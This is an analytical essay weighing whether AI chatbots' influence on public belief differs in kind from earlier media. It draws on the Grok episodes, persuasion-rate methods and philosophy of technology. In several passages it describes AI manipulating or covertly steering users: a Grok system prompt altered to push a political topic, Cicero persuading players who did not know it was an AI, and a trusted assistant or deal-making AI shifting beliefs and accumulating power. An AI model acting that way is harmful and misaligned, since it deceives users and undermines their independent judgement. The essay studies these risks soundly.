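# Is AI's influence on human belief distinctive, or shared by any powerful technology?

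## The objection and what would answer it

Some people warn that artificial intelligence will shape what the public believes. Their warnings mostly concern chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, which answer questions in ordinary language. The parity objection is that whatever they say about AI is equally true of any powerful technology, since print, broadcasting, schools and social media shape beliefs too.

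A sceptic might argue that AI's influence on belief is not distinctive, because new media alarm people and then the alarm passes. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* recounts how a monk called de Strata, when printing was still new in Venice, complained that printers sold indecent books so cheaply that "anyone and everyone procures it", and that young girls were learning sin from Ovid. The Doge ignored him. The think tank Center for Data Innovation (2023) describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear rises, peaks and fades as the public gets used to a new technology; people once expected radio to destroy the record industry. The sceptic could add that minds are hard to change with any tool. In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted effects of AI did not happen. McKenna (2025), who thinks persuasive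 AI is worrying, grants in *Sophistry on steroids?* that fears about bad actors typically apply to any technology this powerful.

### A newspaper and a chatbot

It is a good argument, as a pair of cases shows. A month before Virginia's election for governor in November 2005, the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly gave some people subscriptions to the right-leaning Washington Times and others subscriptions to the left-leaning Washington Post. *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), reports that most of the measured outcomes did not change, but that the Post raised the share of people who said they had voted Democratic by 11.2 percentage points. Even the Washington Times seemed to raise that share, though not by a statistically significant amount. This may be because both papers carried news that reflected well on the Democrat.

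In 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite theme of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

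A newspaper owner who has a headline changed influences readers in much the same way as an owner who slants a chatbot. But two Post subscribers can compare their copies and find the same words, whereas Grok composes an answer for each question. It does so under instructions its users normally do not see, though newspaper readers do not see the editor's memos either. In May 2025 someone altered Grok's instructions without authorization so that it would give "a specific response on a political topic", in the words of an xAI statement carried by IT-Online. Grok had been posting about white genocide in South Africa. xAI then promised to publish its instructions, but in October 2026 Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reported that researchers had found extra instructions, hidden from the user, in some Grok requests.

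### What an owner can change

A language model is a statistical model of text that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers use an enormous body of human writing to estimate which words tend to follow which. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, add that recent systems depend on tens of thousands of people who rate the outputs. Training on such ratings is a main part of post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text. A chatbot is a language model set up for conversation.

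The operator also attaches a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language, to every conversation, and can rewrite it in minutes. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Grok's new system prompt included an instruction to assume that some media information is biased. Users complained of a tilt to the right, and one of them got a reply from Grok that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

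The New York Times tried to measure Grok's political tilt by recreating older versions with xAI's past system prompts and asking each one 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that by July 11, the answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So Grok's owner could shift its answers, but not precisely.

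### Three routes of influence

A chatbot can change a person's beliefs in at least three ways, and even good evidence about one is often little help in judging the others.

The most obvious case is deliberate persuasion, in which a campaign or company sets a chatbot to argue for a conclusion. Persuasion here means giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation means deceiving them or bypassing their reasoning. McKenna holds that persuasion also requires intent. If I adopt a commentator's view on taxes merely because I learn that they hold it, nobody has persuaded me. Since it is doubtful that an AI system intends anything, McKenna attributes the intent to whoever deploys it and treats the system as a technology of persuasion, like radio and television.

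Ordinary answers can have a default slant without any such intent, meaning that they lean one way even when nobody has asked the model to persuade. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) gives an extreme case of influence that no one planned. In 2022 Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, which Google did not want anyone to believe.

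The remaining route is belief offloading, in which people let the AI system weigh the evidence and adopt its conclusion. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets three conditions: the person's belief depends on the system's output, the person reasons from that belief or acts on it, and the belief persists afterwards. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and slowly comes to look and feel like a Waitrose sort of person, though their own beliefs might have led them to ALDI, which is cheaper. Saving a password on a computer is different because it doesn't commit the person to anything.

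Guingrich and colleagues also try to separate offloading from ordinary trust in what other people say. They argue that a human witness passes on a belief, while the model generates a framing that the user would not have produced alone. This distinction seems weaker than the rest of their argument. Their own definition of offloading covers "tools, agents, or institutions", and a voter who follows a union's endorsements at every election appears to meet all three of its conditions.

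Voting also shows the stakes most clearly. Before the 2026 US midterms, the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. A voter who left the decision to a chatbot would in effect have let the choice of chatbot determine the vote. But the researchers used the developer interface. The consumer apps declined the question, although Parikh later got recommendations from them with simple prompts. Begeek also notes that without web access Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, which suggests that much of the slant came from the sources it looked up.

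*AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject differently, by whether AI produces, mediates or receives information. For a question about belief, it seems more useful to divide it by whether the person is judging an argument, absorbing a tilt or not judging at all.

### Three claims in one

"This isn't special to AI" can mean that the problem is not new, that it is no worse than before, or that it needs no special response. People easily move from one of these claims to another, but none follows from the others, and different evidence bears on each.

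Whether the problem is new depends on whether the critic can name a feature of AI's influence for which the sceptic can find no earlier case. The sceptic is right that persuasion itself has a history. Burtell and Woodside write that "Persuasion is not new" before asking what AI changes about it. Farrell and colleagues go further and class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call AI another stage in a long Industrial Revolution. These comparisons may not be reassuring, since on Farrell and colleagues' account the earlier technologies raised justified worries about misinformation and about who holds power, and grouping AI with them makes its potential impact look larger.

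"No worse than before" is a claim about size. Testing it requires giving similar people either the AI system or the best existing alternative and measuring the same outcome for both. It also requires measuring, outside the laboratory, how many people the influence reaches, how long it lasts, and whether rival messages cancel it. On real-world effects, the sceptics Simon and Altay cite a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on vote choice in US general elections. They also cite a study in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. They accept that conversations with language models change opinions, but not that the models are clearly more persuasive than the best existing messages. Simon adds, in Transformer's *AI is persuasive,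 but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, that the AI experiments paid people to take part.

The main bottleneck the objection identifies is attention, since people can't be persuaded by a message they never see. This is a strong argument against concerns about deliberate persuasion, where a campaign has to pay to reach voters. It is much weaker against concerns about slant and offloading, because the user has already come to the chatbot with a question and is waiting for the answer. Evidence of harm from slant or offloading would have to come from what people do in ordinary use, not from campaign experiments.

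The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* suggests that a handful of AI systems may be restoring a shared reality that social media had fractured. If so, AI's influence on belief would differ from social media's and improve on it, at least until someone interferes with one of those systems.

The claim that AI needs no special response is about law and institutions. The Center for Data Innovation draws on cases where the public adapted, markets adjusted and the feared harms mostly did not occur. But adapting to print involved developing editors, peer review and libel law, and Farrell and colleagues stress that such institutions took sustained effort by people inside and outside the trade. If AI is like print, that is a reason to build equivalent institutions for it.

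Whether existing rules cover the new conduct would count as evidence. Burtell and Woodside give the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising but does not evaluate boasts such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because customers discount them when they come from an advertiser. Customers may not discount the same boast from an assistant they trust, so the rule might need changing even though the boast is not new. Conversely, a new kind of swindle may need no new law if fraud is already illegal whatever tool the swindler uses.

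### Degree, kind and the nearest precedent

AI differs from earlier media in kind if it has a feature that none of them had, and in degree if it has more or less of a feature they also had. A difference in degree can matter, though people tend to assume that only a difference in kind would. De Strata's complaint was largely about price. Ovid had circulated in manuscript for centuries, and the press let more people afford a copy. That was a difference in degree, and print still played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

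Speed does not settle the question either. The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* argues that a transformation can be slow and still be different in kind from earlier ones.

The fairest way to look for a difference is to compare AI, one feature at a time, with its nearest precedent, the earlier medium, profession or practice that comes closest on that feature. AI is usually compared with the printing press, which is often the wrong precedent. *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press*, an essay by a teacher of critical thinking, describes people in the classroom who answer every worry about AI by saying that books are technology too. The essay replies that rats and humans are both living things, yet nobody concludes that killing one is as bad as killing the other. It then lists real differences between books and chatbots. A serious book demands effort, its author is identifiable and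 its text is fixed, while a chatbot composes a fresh reply to each prompt.

These differences between AI and a book are real, but a private tutor is a harder comparison. A tutor also replies to the question a pupil has just asked, as does a salesman, and an unsigned encyclopedia entry also has no visible author. Showing that AI is unlike a book therefore leaves open whether it is unlike a tutor.

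The method can mislead in both directions. A critic can always describe a feature so narrowly that nothing earlier has it, so the feature has to be one that plausibly affects belief. A sceptic can match AI's responsiveness to a tutor's and its reach to television's, and ignore that no tutor had television's audience. Farrell and colleagues, who argue for continuity, describe large models as a new combination of older features. If only the combination is new, the comparison has to consider the features together as well as separately.

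### How to measure a change of mind

Studies of influence report results in several units, and mixing them causes much confusion. A percentage-point effect is the difference between people who got a message and people who did not, either in their average score on a scale from 0 to 100 or in the share who hold a view. If average support for a policy is 55 among people who got the message and 50 among those who did not, the effect is 5 points.

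An effect in standard deviations is that difference divided by the usual spread of answers, which makes it possible to compare studies that use different scales. A 5-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if the spread is 25 points, and 0.5 if the spread is 10.

Neither unit takes account of how many people received the message, or how many agreed with it already. The persuasion rate does. It estimates the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

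f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treated group and C is the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that do the thing in question, such as voting for a party. eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would have acted without it. The formula assumes that the people who act in either group are those who would have acted anyway (y0), plus a fraction f of the people who were not yet convinced and whom the message reached. Subtracting the control group's share from the treated group's and solving for f gives the formula, which is multiplied by 100 to give a percentage.

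In an invented example, a television channel reaches 40% of people in treated towns and 10% in other towns. Support for a party is 33% in the treated towns and 30% in the others. Researchers can rarely observe y0, so they use yC instead, which here is 30%. Then f = 100 × 0.03/0.30 × 1/0.70, or about 14%. The 3-point shift means that the channel persuaded roughly one in seven of the people it reached who would not otherwise have supported the party. Using yC makes little difference here, because solving for y0 gives 29% and f stays at about 14%. The approximation is less accurate when much of the control group has received the message and the effect is large.

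Adjusting for exposure can change a comparison. Fox News raised the Republican vote share by only 0.4 points in the towns that got the channel, while the Washington Post's effect was 11.2 points. But DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rates at 11.6% and 20%. Most of the gap in points came from how many people were exposed.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula for the persuasion rate often overstates the true causal rate, which is the chance that someone acts after getting the message, given that they would not have acted without it. In a chatbot experiment where everyone in the treated group talks to the chatbot and nobody in the control group does, eT is 1 and eC is 0, so the formula reduces to 100 × (yT − yC)/(1 − yC). This gives the rate under guaranteed exposure and does not measure how many people would have started the conversation without being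 paid. The survey by DellaVigna and Gentzkow also concentrates on behaviour in the field and leaves out laboratory studies, so comparing its rates with a shift in stated opinion just after a chat means comparing behaviour such as voting with answers to a questionnaire.

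## Philosophical arguments for and against a difference in kind

Better measurements would not settle the parity objection, because it is also a piece of reasoning, and the reasoning can fail whatever the numbers are. Written out in steps, it goes:

1. AI shapes what people believe.
2. Print, broadcasting, schools and social media also shape what people believe.
3. So shaping belief is not special to AI.
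4. A problem that is not special to AI is no reason to worry about AI.
5. So AI's influence on belief is no reason to worry about AI.

Premise 4 is false. Lead poisoned people through water pipes and paint long before refiners added it to petrol in the 1920s. Lead poisoning was not a new problem, but it was still a very good reason to worry about petrol.

A careful sceptic would replace premise 4 with the claim that people who accept the influence of newspapers and schools should, to be consistent, accept similar influence from AI. This premise is much better, but it only helps the sceptic if AI's influence is similar in the respects that matter and people were right to accept the earlier influence. Someone who finds the comparison convincing could just as consistently conclude that they should have worried more about earlier technologies such as television.

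The step to line 3 is also less informative than it looks, because "shapes what people believe" describes both a weather forecast and a show trial. Any new influence on belief would have a precedent under a description that broad.

### The dispute over computers

Philosophers argued over much the same question when computers spread. James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), observed that computers can carry out almost any task that someone can describe as a series of logical steps, so they keep giving people options that no existing policy covers. He called these gaps "policy vacuums". Walter Maner, in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996), made the stronger claim that some moral problems depend on a property that only computers have, and would never have arisen without them. His test was whether anyone could find a satisfactory analogy that didn't involve a computer.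 Deborah Johnson, whose textbook *Computer Ethics* also first appeared in 1985, thought that computers produce new species of old moral problems.

Herman Tavani's *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics* (2002) identified a mistake that is easy to make on Maner's side, which is to infer that some of the moral problems computers raise are unique because computers have unique features. Those features may have nothing to do with the problems. It would be the same mistake to infer that AI's influence on belief is of a new kind because no earlier medium wrote by predicting the next word. A false claim about a vaccine, for example, deceives its reader in the same way whether a language model or a typist produced it.

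Johnson's position is probably the most useful of these for the present question because it allows for old problems that still need new work, much as a new strain of influenza may need a new vaccine. Moor's policy vacuums don't require uniqueness either, since one can arise simply because something expensive has become cheap.

### Plato on writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will weaken memory, because people will rely on marks outside themselves instead of exercising their memories, and that they will seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions. It repeats the same words to everyone, whether or not they are fit to read them, and it needs its author to defend it.

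Sceptics often cite Thamus's complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory, since writing spread anyway and the complaint survives only because Plato wrote it down. But Thamus may have been right about the effect. Few people in literate societies can recite an epic, though that loss turned out to be worth bearing.

Thamus's complaint fits chatbots better than it fits scrolls, because the owner of a scroll still has to read and judge it. Socrates's complaint hardly fits chatbots at all, since they answer questions and adapt to the person asking. It is less clear that a chatbot can defend a text in the way Socrates wanted. An author under challenge defends a claim they hold, whereas a chatbot will often defend a claim for one user and attack it for the next.

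McKenna draws on the history of writing to suggest that language models may do something new. Books, and later computers, stored information outside people's heads, but someone still had to read the material before anyone could get a summary. A language model can summarize material that nobody has read, so a whole society could in principle hold views about a body of evidence that no living person has read. McKenna connects this with John Stuart Mill's worry about people repeating opinions without knowing the reasons for them, but is undecided, because it is unclear why the availability of summaries would make people stop reading and arguing. Ministers have governed from digests for centuries, although their civil servants had read the files.

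### Technologies that carry no message

The strongest version of parity goes well beyond media. It holds that technologies change moral beliefs without telling anyone anything.

Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), argued that physical designs can settle political questions. His famous example was the low bridges over the parkways to Long Island's beaches, which supposedly kept out buses and so the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them. Historians have since disputed the story. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), list six ways in which technology alters moral beliefs and practices. Without conveying a message, a technology can add options, make decisions easier or harder, enable new relationships, change what people expect of each other within relationships, shift the balance of power, or change how people perceive a situation.

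In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina draw on the philosopher John Dewey to explain how technology changes values. When a technology creates a situation that people's existing values don't resolve, they have to work out what to do, and their values may change as a result. For example, mechanical ventilators kept patients breathing after their brains had stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether such patients were alive. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed permanent loss of brain function as a new criterion of death. Many people now believe that someone with a beating heart can be dead, a change in belief that the ventilator helped cause without producing any arguments.

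AI very likely changes beliefs in this way too. Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, study how images and stories affect what people can imagine becoming. They asked the image generator DALL-E for pictures of Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040. The pictures showed holographic tablets and drones but no change in social and political rules, even though Iranian schoolgirls had recently been protesting against compulsory hijab. This was an informal test of one system, but it shows how a picture can make one future look natural without anybody arguing for it.

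Fazelpour and Magnani call AI's influence "ecological", meaning that it transforms the whole environment in which people produce culture rather than just adding one more tool to it. They credit the idea to the media critic Neil Postman, who meant it to apply to technological change in general. So AI shares this kind of influence with print and television, however fast the change is happening now.

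The sceptic is right that technologies other than AI and media also influence moral belief. But nobody chose the belief that the ventilator produced, and nobody could have reset ventilators overnight to produce the opposite one. Elon Musk, by contrast, promised that Grok would give a different answer by the next morning, and it did. A critic can accept everything that Winner, Danaher, Sætra, van de Poel and Kudina say and still object to influence that an owner can steer. Owners could also steer newspapers, so the comparison has to return to media and professions.

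### Hypersuasion, or just more of it

Floridi (2024), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI's problems into old ones it has made worse, old ones it has reshaped, and unprecedented ones. One problem Floridi classes as unprecedented is "hypersuasion", a pervasive ability to limit people's free choices and guide their thoughts, feelings and actions in directions that algorithms have set in advance.

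The examples only weakly support classifying hypersuasion as unprecedented. They are recommender systems, filter bubbles, micro-targeted campaigns and deepfakes, and people blamed social media for most of these before chatbots were common. Floridi's argument rests on better personalization, efficiency and prediction, but earlier persuaders had all three to a lesser degree. By Floridi's own scheme, hypersuasion seems to belong with the old problems that AI has made worse.

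Burtell and Woodside describe specific ways AI could change persuasion. An AI system can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will be most persuasive. It doesn't get tired or lose patience, and it has no reputation to protect as a person does. A doctor may see a patient every few months to encourage exercise, while an AI system can check in as often as works best and adjust its approach based on results from every other patient. It can also play the role of a mental health professional and gain trust it hasn't earned.

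They also list weaknesses. The system has no body and no experience of its own, so it reviews restaurants without ever having tasted food. People may also distrust a new technology, especially one controlled by a company or government they dislike. Part of this list is out of date, since chatbots now have fluent voices. One of their examples suggests that these weaknesses were never decisive. In 2022 Meta's system Cicero came first in an eight-game online tournament of Diplomacy, a board game that players win largely by persuading others to form alliances. It faced 21 people, who learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

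Almost everything on the list of strengths has a human counterpart. Burtell and Woodside themselves compare the choice among drafts to having a team of speechwriters. These are differences of degree, though they may be very large, since few people can afford a team of speechwriters for every conversation.

McKenna grants the sceptic even more, by assuming that AI persuades only about as well as people do. McKenna argues that there is still reason to worry, because AI can produce so many arguments and a small number of companies control it. People can't think of every argument for themselves, so they depend on what McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of reasons that friends, journalists, universities and think tanks put into circulation. Ideally it contains a fair sample of the arguments on each side. Someone who can generate millions of arguments can change that sample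 without telling a lie or making a bad argument.

To sceptics who doubt that AI's influence is distinctive, this warning seems the least exotic. It is also the hardest to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on AI having any new power over the mind. McKenna rejects the idea that being persuaded by a chatbot is irrational in itself. Someone who changes their mind about tax after hearing good arguments from a chatbot has responded to evidence. A well-informed friend might be a better source, but few people have friends who are well informed about everything, and a badly informed friend is a worse source than the chatbot.

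### Private conversations

Fazelpour and Magnani think AI's influence may be stronger than that of books, films and advertisements, and harder to resist, because much of it happens in personal exchanges that other people never see. By contrast, anyone can show others an advertisement and argue about it in public. People ask AI systems about their careers, health and love lives. Burtell and Woodside describe Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot whose designers explicitly aimed for long conversations. Its sessions averaged 23 turns, according to the company's own study, compared with nine for text conversations between people.

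Private, intimate and centrally directed influence is very old. A tutor's influence is private, but a confessor's is a closer match to AI's. For centuries, Catholic priests across Europe heard confessions they were forbidden to repeat, and they had all learned from the same Church what counted as a sin.

A conversation with a chatbot usually leaves a record on the company's servers, so the operator can study millions of exchanges that no outsider can compare. The Church had no such record, so a bishop who wanted to know which words persuaded sinners had to rely on what priests could tell him in general terms. Social media companies are a recent precedent because they have long held their users' private messages, but they mostly carried words that people had written to each other.

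### Text written for one reader

A ghostwriter also composes to order and out of sight, and a good canvasser adapts every sentence to the person at the door.

*Against AI Exceptionalism* (2026), an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine signed by the language model ChatGPT 5.4, argues that AI is one more helper of this sort. The essay is about writing and says little about belief. Its reasoning is that writers have always depended on editors, teachers, earlier books and a language they didn't invent, so AI "changes the scale of assistance" and nothing deeper. It adds that critics who disagree are comparing AI-assisted writing with the work of a solitary author who never existed.

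That argument carries over to belief quite well, since nobody ever formed their opinions unaided either, as McKenna also stresses. The essay also argues that a sentence matters for what it does for readers, and that critics care too much about where it came from. This is plausible for a joke or a textbook explanation, but it carries over badly to belief. When readers meet a claim about growth and tax rates that they can't check, the source is most of what they have to go on. Floridi makes the related point that it matters a great deal whether Anne Frank or ChatGPT wrote a page of a diary. The essay leaves disclosure and trust for another discussion, but belief depends mostly on them.

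Only the low cost of tailored text is still new. Burtell and Woodside point out that a company can't film hundreds of versions of a celebrity's advertisement, one for each customer. A companion chatbot could recommend a restaurant that pays for the mention, or ask its user about last night's debate and gently cast doubt on one of the candidates. How much this matters depends on whether tailoring works. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford notes that personalizing a message has had little or no effect in experiments, and concludes that language models persuade the way people do, with evidence and argument.

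### Letting someone else judge

Guingrich and colleagues treat belief offloading as a matter of degree. A person can offload a belief while feeling entirely independent, because offloading depends on where the belief came from, which people often don't know.

They also explain why some borrowed beliefs matter more than others. On the psychological model they use, beliefs form a network with stronger and weaker links. A change to a central belief affects all the beliefs closely tied to it, while a change to an outlying one affects hardly any others. So a person who lets a chatbot decide which sources are honest gives it much more influence over their other beliefs than someone who lets it decide which supermarket is nearest.

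A teacher is a stronger precedent for AI's influence on belief than an encyclopaedia, which supplies facts and leaves the reader to decide what to do with them. Children adopt whole frameworks from their teachers, including ideas about whom to trust, and later experience them as their own. Good teachers also find new ways of framing things for a particular pupil, an ability that Guingrich and colleagues think sets a model apart from a human witness.

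Two differences seem more important. The first is that a chatbot stays available for life, whereas teaching ends and a good teacher wants the pupil to manage without help. The second is that a chatbot covers every subject, so the same source can advise on a rash, a mortgage and an election. A parish priest who was the only literate man in his village came close to that range, so this again looks like a difference of degree. The degree matters, though, because people usually notice a bad adviser by comparing the advice with somebody else's, as when a friend in the Cambridge example eventually mentions that ALDI is cheaper.

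### Arguers for hire

People who argue for something usually have a stake in it. They believe the claim, or at least need to appear to, and they suffer if others catch them out. A chatbot has no such stake if, as McKenna assumes, it has no beliefs. On request, it will argue that eating meat is wrong and then argue the opposite.

The ancient Greek sophists taught people to argue for any conclusion, for a fee. The philosopher Carneades is an even closer precedent. In Rome in 155 BC, he spoke in favour of justice one day and against it the next, and Cato the Elder wanted him out of the city. *Illusory Arguments by Artificial Agents* (2024) uses "sophistry" for reasoning that is persuasive but logically invalid, which is a narrower complaint. McKenna's arguer for hire may offer valid arguments, but the trouble is that they are available for any conclusion.

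It is also not obvious that an argument is worse because its source has no stake in it, since the people who lie are those with a stake. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. McKenna considers the comparison with AI systems and finds that it fits them in an unusually literal way.

An advertising agency makes a clearer contrast with a chatbot than a sophist does. The agency needn't believe that the soap it advertises is any good, but a client ordered the advertisement, and a regulator or a customer can hold that client responsible. The audience also knows that it is looking at an advertisement. When a chatbot gives an ordinary answer that nobody commissioned, no client is behind the claim, and the user has not been warned to expect salesmanship. The lack of a speaker who answers for the claim is a real gap, but institutions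 could fill it, for example through a law that makes the company responsible for what its system tells people.

*Against AI Exceptionalism* happens to illustrate the gap. According to its author note, ChatGPT 5.4, which wrote the piece, had a withdrawal date of 23 July 2026, two weeks after publication. A reader with an objection in August could no longer write to the author, only to the magazine.

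### A few owners

Only a few companies can build the most capable models. Fazelpour and Magnani add that a varied culture tends to correct its oddities, because a silly ideal in one film competes with different ideals in others. If most people consult the same few AI systems, an accident of training can become a norm, and errors that would have cancelled out may instead push beliefs in the same direction.

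Earlier societies concentrated influence over belief more than this. The BBC was Britain's only television broadcaster until 1955. In 1988 Parliament gave state schools in England and Wales a national curriculum, so one authority decided what millions of children should learn. Authoritarian states have controlled all of the press and broadcasting. By comparison, the chatbot market is competitive, and its products give differing answers, as Grok and OpenAI's model did when the Convovo researchers told them to pick candidates.

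Control over AI is also looser than McKenna's argument suggests. Burtell and Woodside calculated in 2023 that anyone could run an openly released model the size of GPT-3 on rented hardware for less than 20 dollars an hour. Fazelpour and Magnani reply that computing power, data and the techniques for shaping a model's behaviour remain concentrated, and that customizing somebody else's model means choosing among options its developer set. Both points are correct. A propagandist doesn't need to own a leading model, but the companies that own these models set the defaults most people encounter.

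The comparison with broadcasters and curricula shows two differences that favour the critic. First, a curriculum is a public document, and it reaches pupils through thousands of teachers who are free to add a doubt or skip a page. Second, the BBC could reach everyone but had no way to answer individual listeners, while confessors could answer individuals but no pope could change what they all advised overnight. An AI company can come close to reaching everyone, answering each person individually, and changing all the advice overnight. A critic can say they know of no earlier institution with that combination, which is a stronger claim than any single feature supports.

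Persuasive AI would be a problem even if the people using it had good intentions. McKenna imagines health officials using a persuasive chatbot to get more people to take a new vaccine. People who trust the vaccine will see this as a public service, while those who don't will see it as manipulation. A rule that AI may argue only for what is true would not settle the dispute, because the two groups disagree about what is true. People have had the same dispute over national curricula since governments began writing them.

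### A medium with aims of its own

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems are becoming epistemic agents. Such a system, unlike a printing press, pursues goals to do with knowledge without continuous human input, and its actions change the information that other people find. One of their examples is an AI influencer that a human supplies with a worldview and then leaves to promote it in thousands of simultaneous online relationships. Another is an AI archivist that keeps reorganizing a store of documents, which affects what later generations can easily find.

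Marchal and colleagues set aside the disputed question of whether such systems really have beliefs or intentions, and focus on what the systems do. Burtell and Woodside give a reason to expect behaviour that no owner asked for, since developers don't write a model's habits into it line by line and nobody yet knows how to make sure it is honest. Burtell and Woodside also discuss the worry that a system rewarded for predicting its users could learn to make them more predictable. Researchers at Berkeley found a related effect in simulated users, whose preferences shifted differently than they would have naturally, but it is unclear whether this happens to real people.

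If AI has aims in this sense, it differs in kind from the press, radio and television, but not from the people who work there. Newspaper owners have had to deal with editors who had opinions, and ministers with officials who quietly preferred a different policy. These staff are the right precedent for AI, and societies know a good deal about managing them. Law, professional norms and the prospect of dismissal developed around familiar human failings over a very long time, as Burtell and Woodside point out, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems.

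Newsroom staff also differ from one another, so an order to slant coverage has to get past people who may leak it or resign over it. Ten thousand copies of one model have the same dispositions, so if one follows or departs from the order, the others probably will too. Of the proposed differences, this one comes closest to a difference in kind among media, but its central fact is also the least certain.

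### Persuasion beyond human ability

The arguments so far concern systems that persuade about as well as people do. A further argument is that future systems will persuade far better, and that a large enough gap would make the precedents useless.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, written when GPT-3 was a leading model, Barnes gives arguments for and against superhuman persuasion. Barnes's best evidence against it is that evolution would have selected against people whom strangers could easily manipulate, so there shouldn't be simple tricks that work on everyone. The historical record is consistent with this. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for methods of mind control with little success, and only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

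One argument for a difference in kind is that persuaders have always been short of time with each person, and an AI companion could have that time with everybody. Friends and partners probably change people's views much more than advertisements do, and the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time and information about their target, set a lower bound on how much persuasion is possible. Data to train an AI to persuade would not be hard to get. At 20 dollars an hour, 100 million dollars would pay participants for five million hours, or 30 million ten-minute conversations after which they report what they think.

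Barnes also describes an assistant that doesn't need charisma. It answers everyday questions correctly, and because its user can check those answers, they come to trust it on matters they can't check, until it is summarizing the news for them. This now sounds like assistants that already exist, but it was a forecast when Barnes described it. Barnes put the chance that such an assistant would be technically possible well before AI capable of long-term strategic planning at 30%, and the chance of an AI that could win over a forewarned stranger at 15%, but called the numbers "very made-up".

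We can also put a lower bound on AI's persuasive power without assuming manipulation. The easiest way to get people to do something is often to find an action that is in their interest and show them that it is. Lyndon Johnson rose to power in the US Senate partly in this way, as Robert Caro recounts in *Master of the Senate*. The post of Democratic leader carried little formal authority, but Johnson learned what each senator wanted and arranged exchanges of committee seats that left them better off and in his debt. An AI system that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals of this kind. Honest persuasion alone might then make it superhumanly persuasive, and any trickery would add to that. Although each person who accepted a deal would gain from it, together they might hand over more power than any of them wanted to.

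*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats human and AI persuaders alike and proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Checking a message that someone else has found is comparatively easy. A listener may therefore have all the relevant facts without having put them together, and a persuader who searches better can show them a connection they missed. This is a reason to take seriously the idea that AI's influence is distinctive. However, the theorem concerns the hardest cases, which an AI may also be unable to solve.

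A weakness of the argument from honest persuasion is that it concerns getting people to act, and it works best when there is a good deal nobody has noticed. Changing someone's mind about abortion or immigration is different, because the arguments are familiar and there may be no undiscovered fact that would change their mind. Public health campaigns have told people the truth about exercise for decades, with modest results. A defender could reply that many people prefer an evening on the sofa, so the campaigns never offered them anything they wanted. But that reply reduces "in their interest" to whatever people are already inclined to do, which makes the lower bound much less alarming.

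The main reply to all these forecasts is that listeners limit how far they can be persuaded. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than critics of propaganda suppose. He says most mass persuasion fails because people look for signs that a speaker is incompetent or has different interests. McKenna accepts this and doubts that any technology will overcome this resistance, because there may be a limit to how persuadable people are.

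Vigilance seems a good defence against a stranger with something to sell, but it is weaker against Barnes's assistant, which has passed the checks that vigilant people make. It shouldn't stop sound arguments at all, since Mercier thinks people are vigilant so that they can safely accept good reasons from others. Vigilance therefore limits deception by distrusted sources but leaves the other two routes largely open. The reply is also based on how people deal with other people, and nobody knows how well it will hold for an AI, whose interests are so hard to judge.

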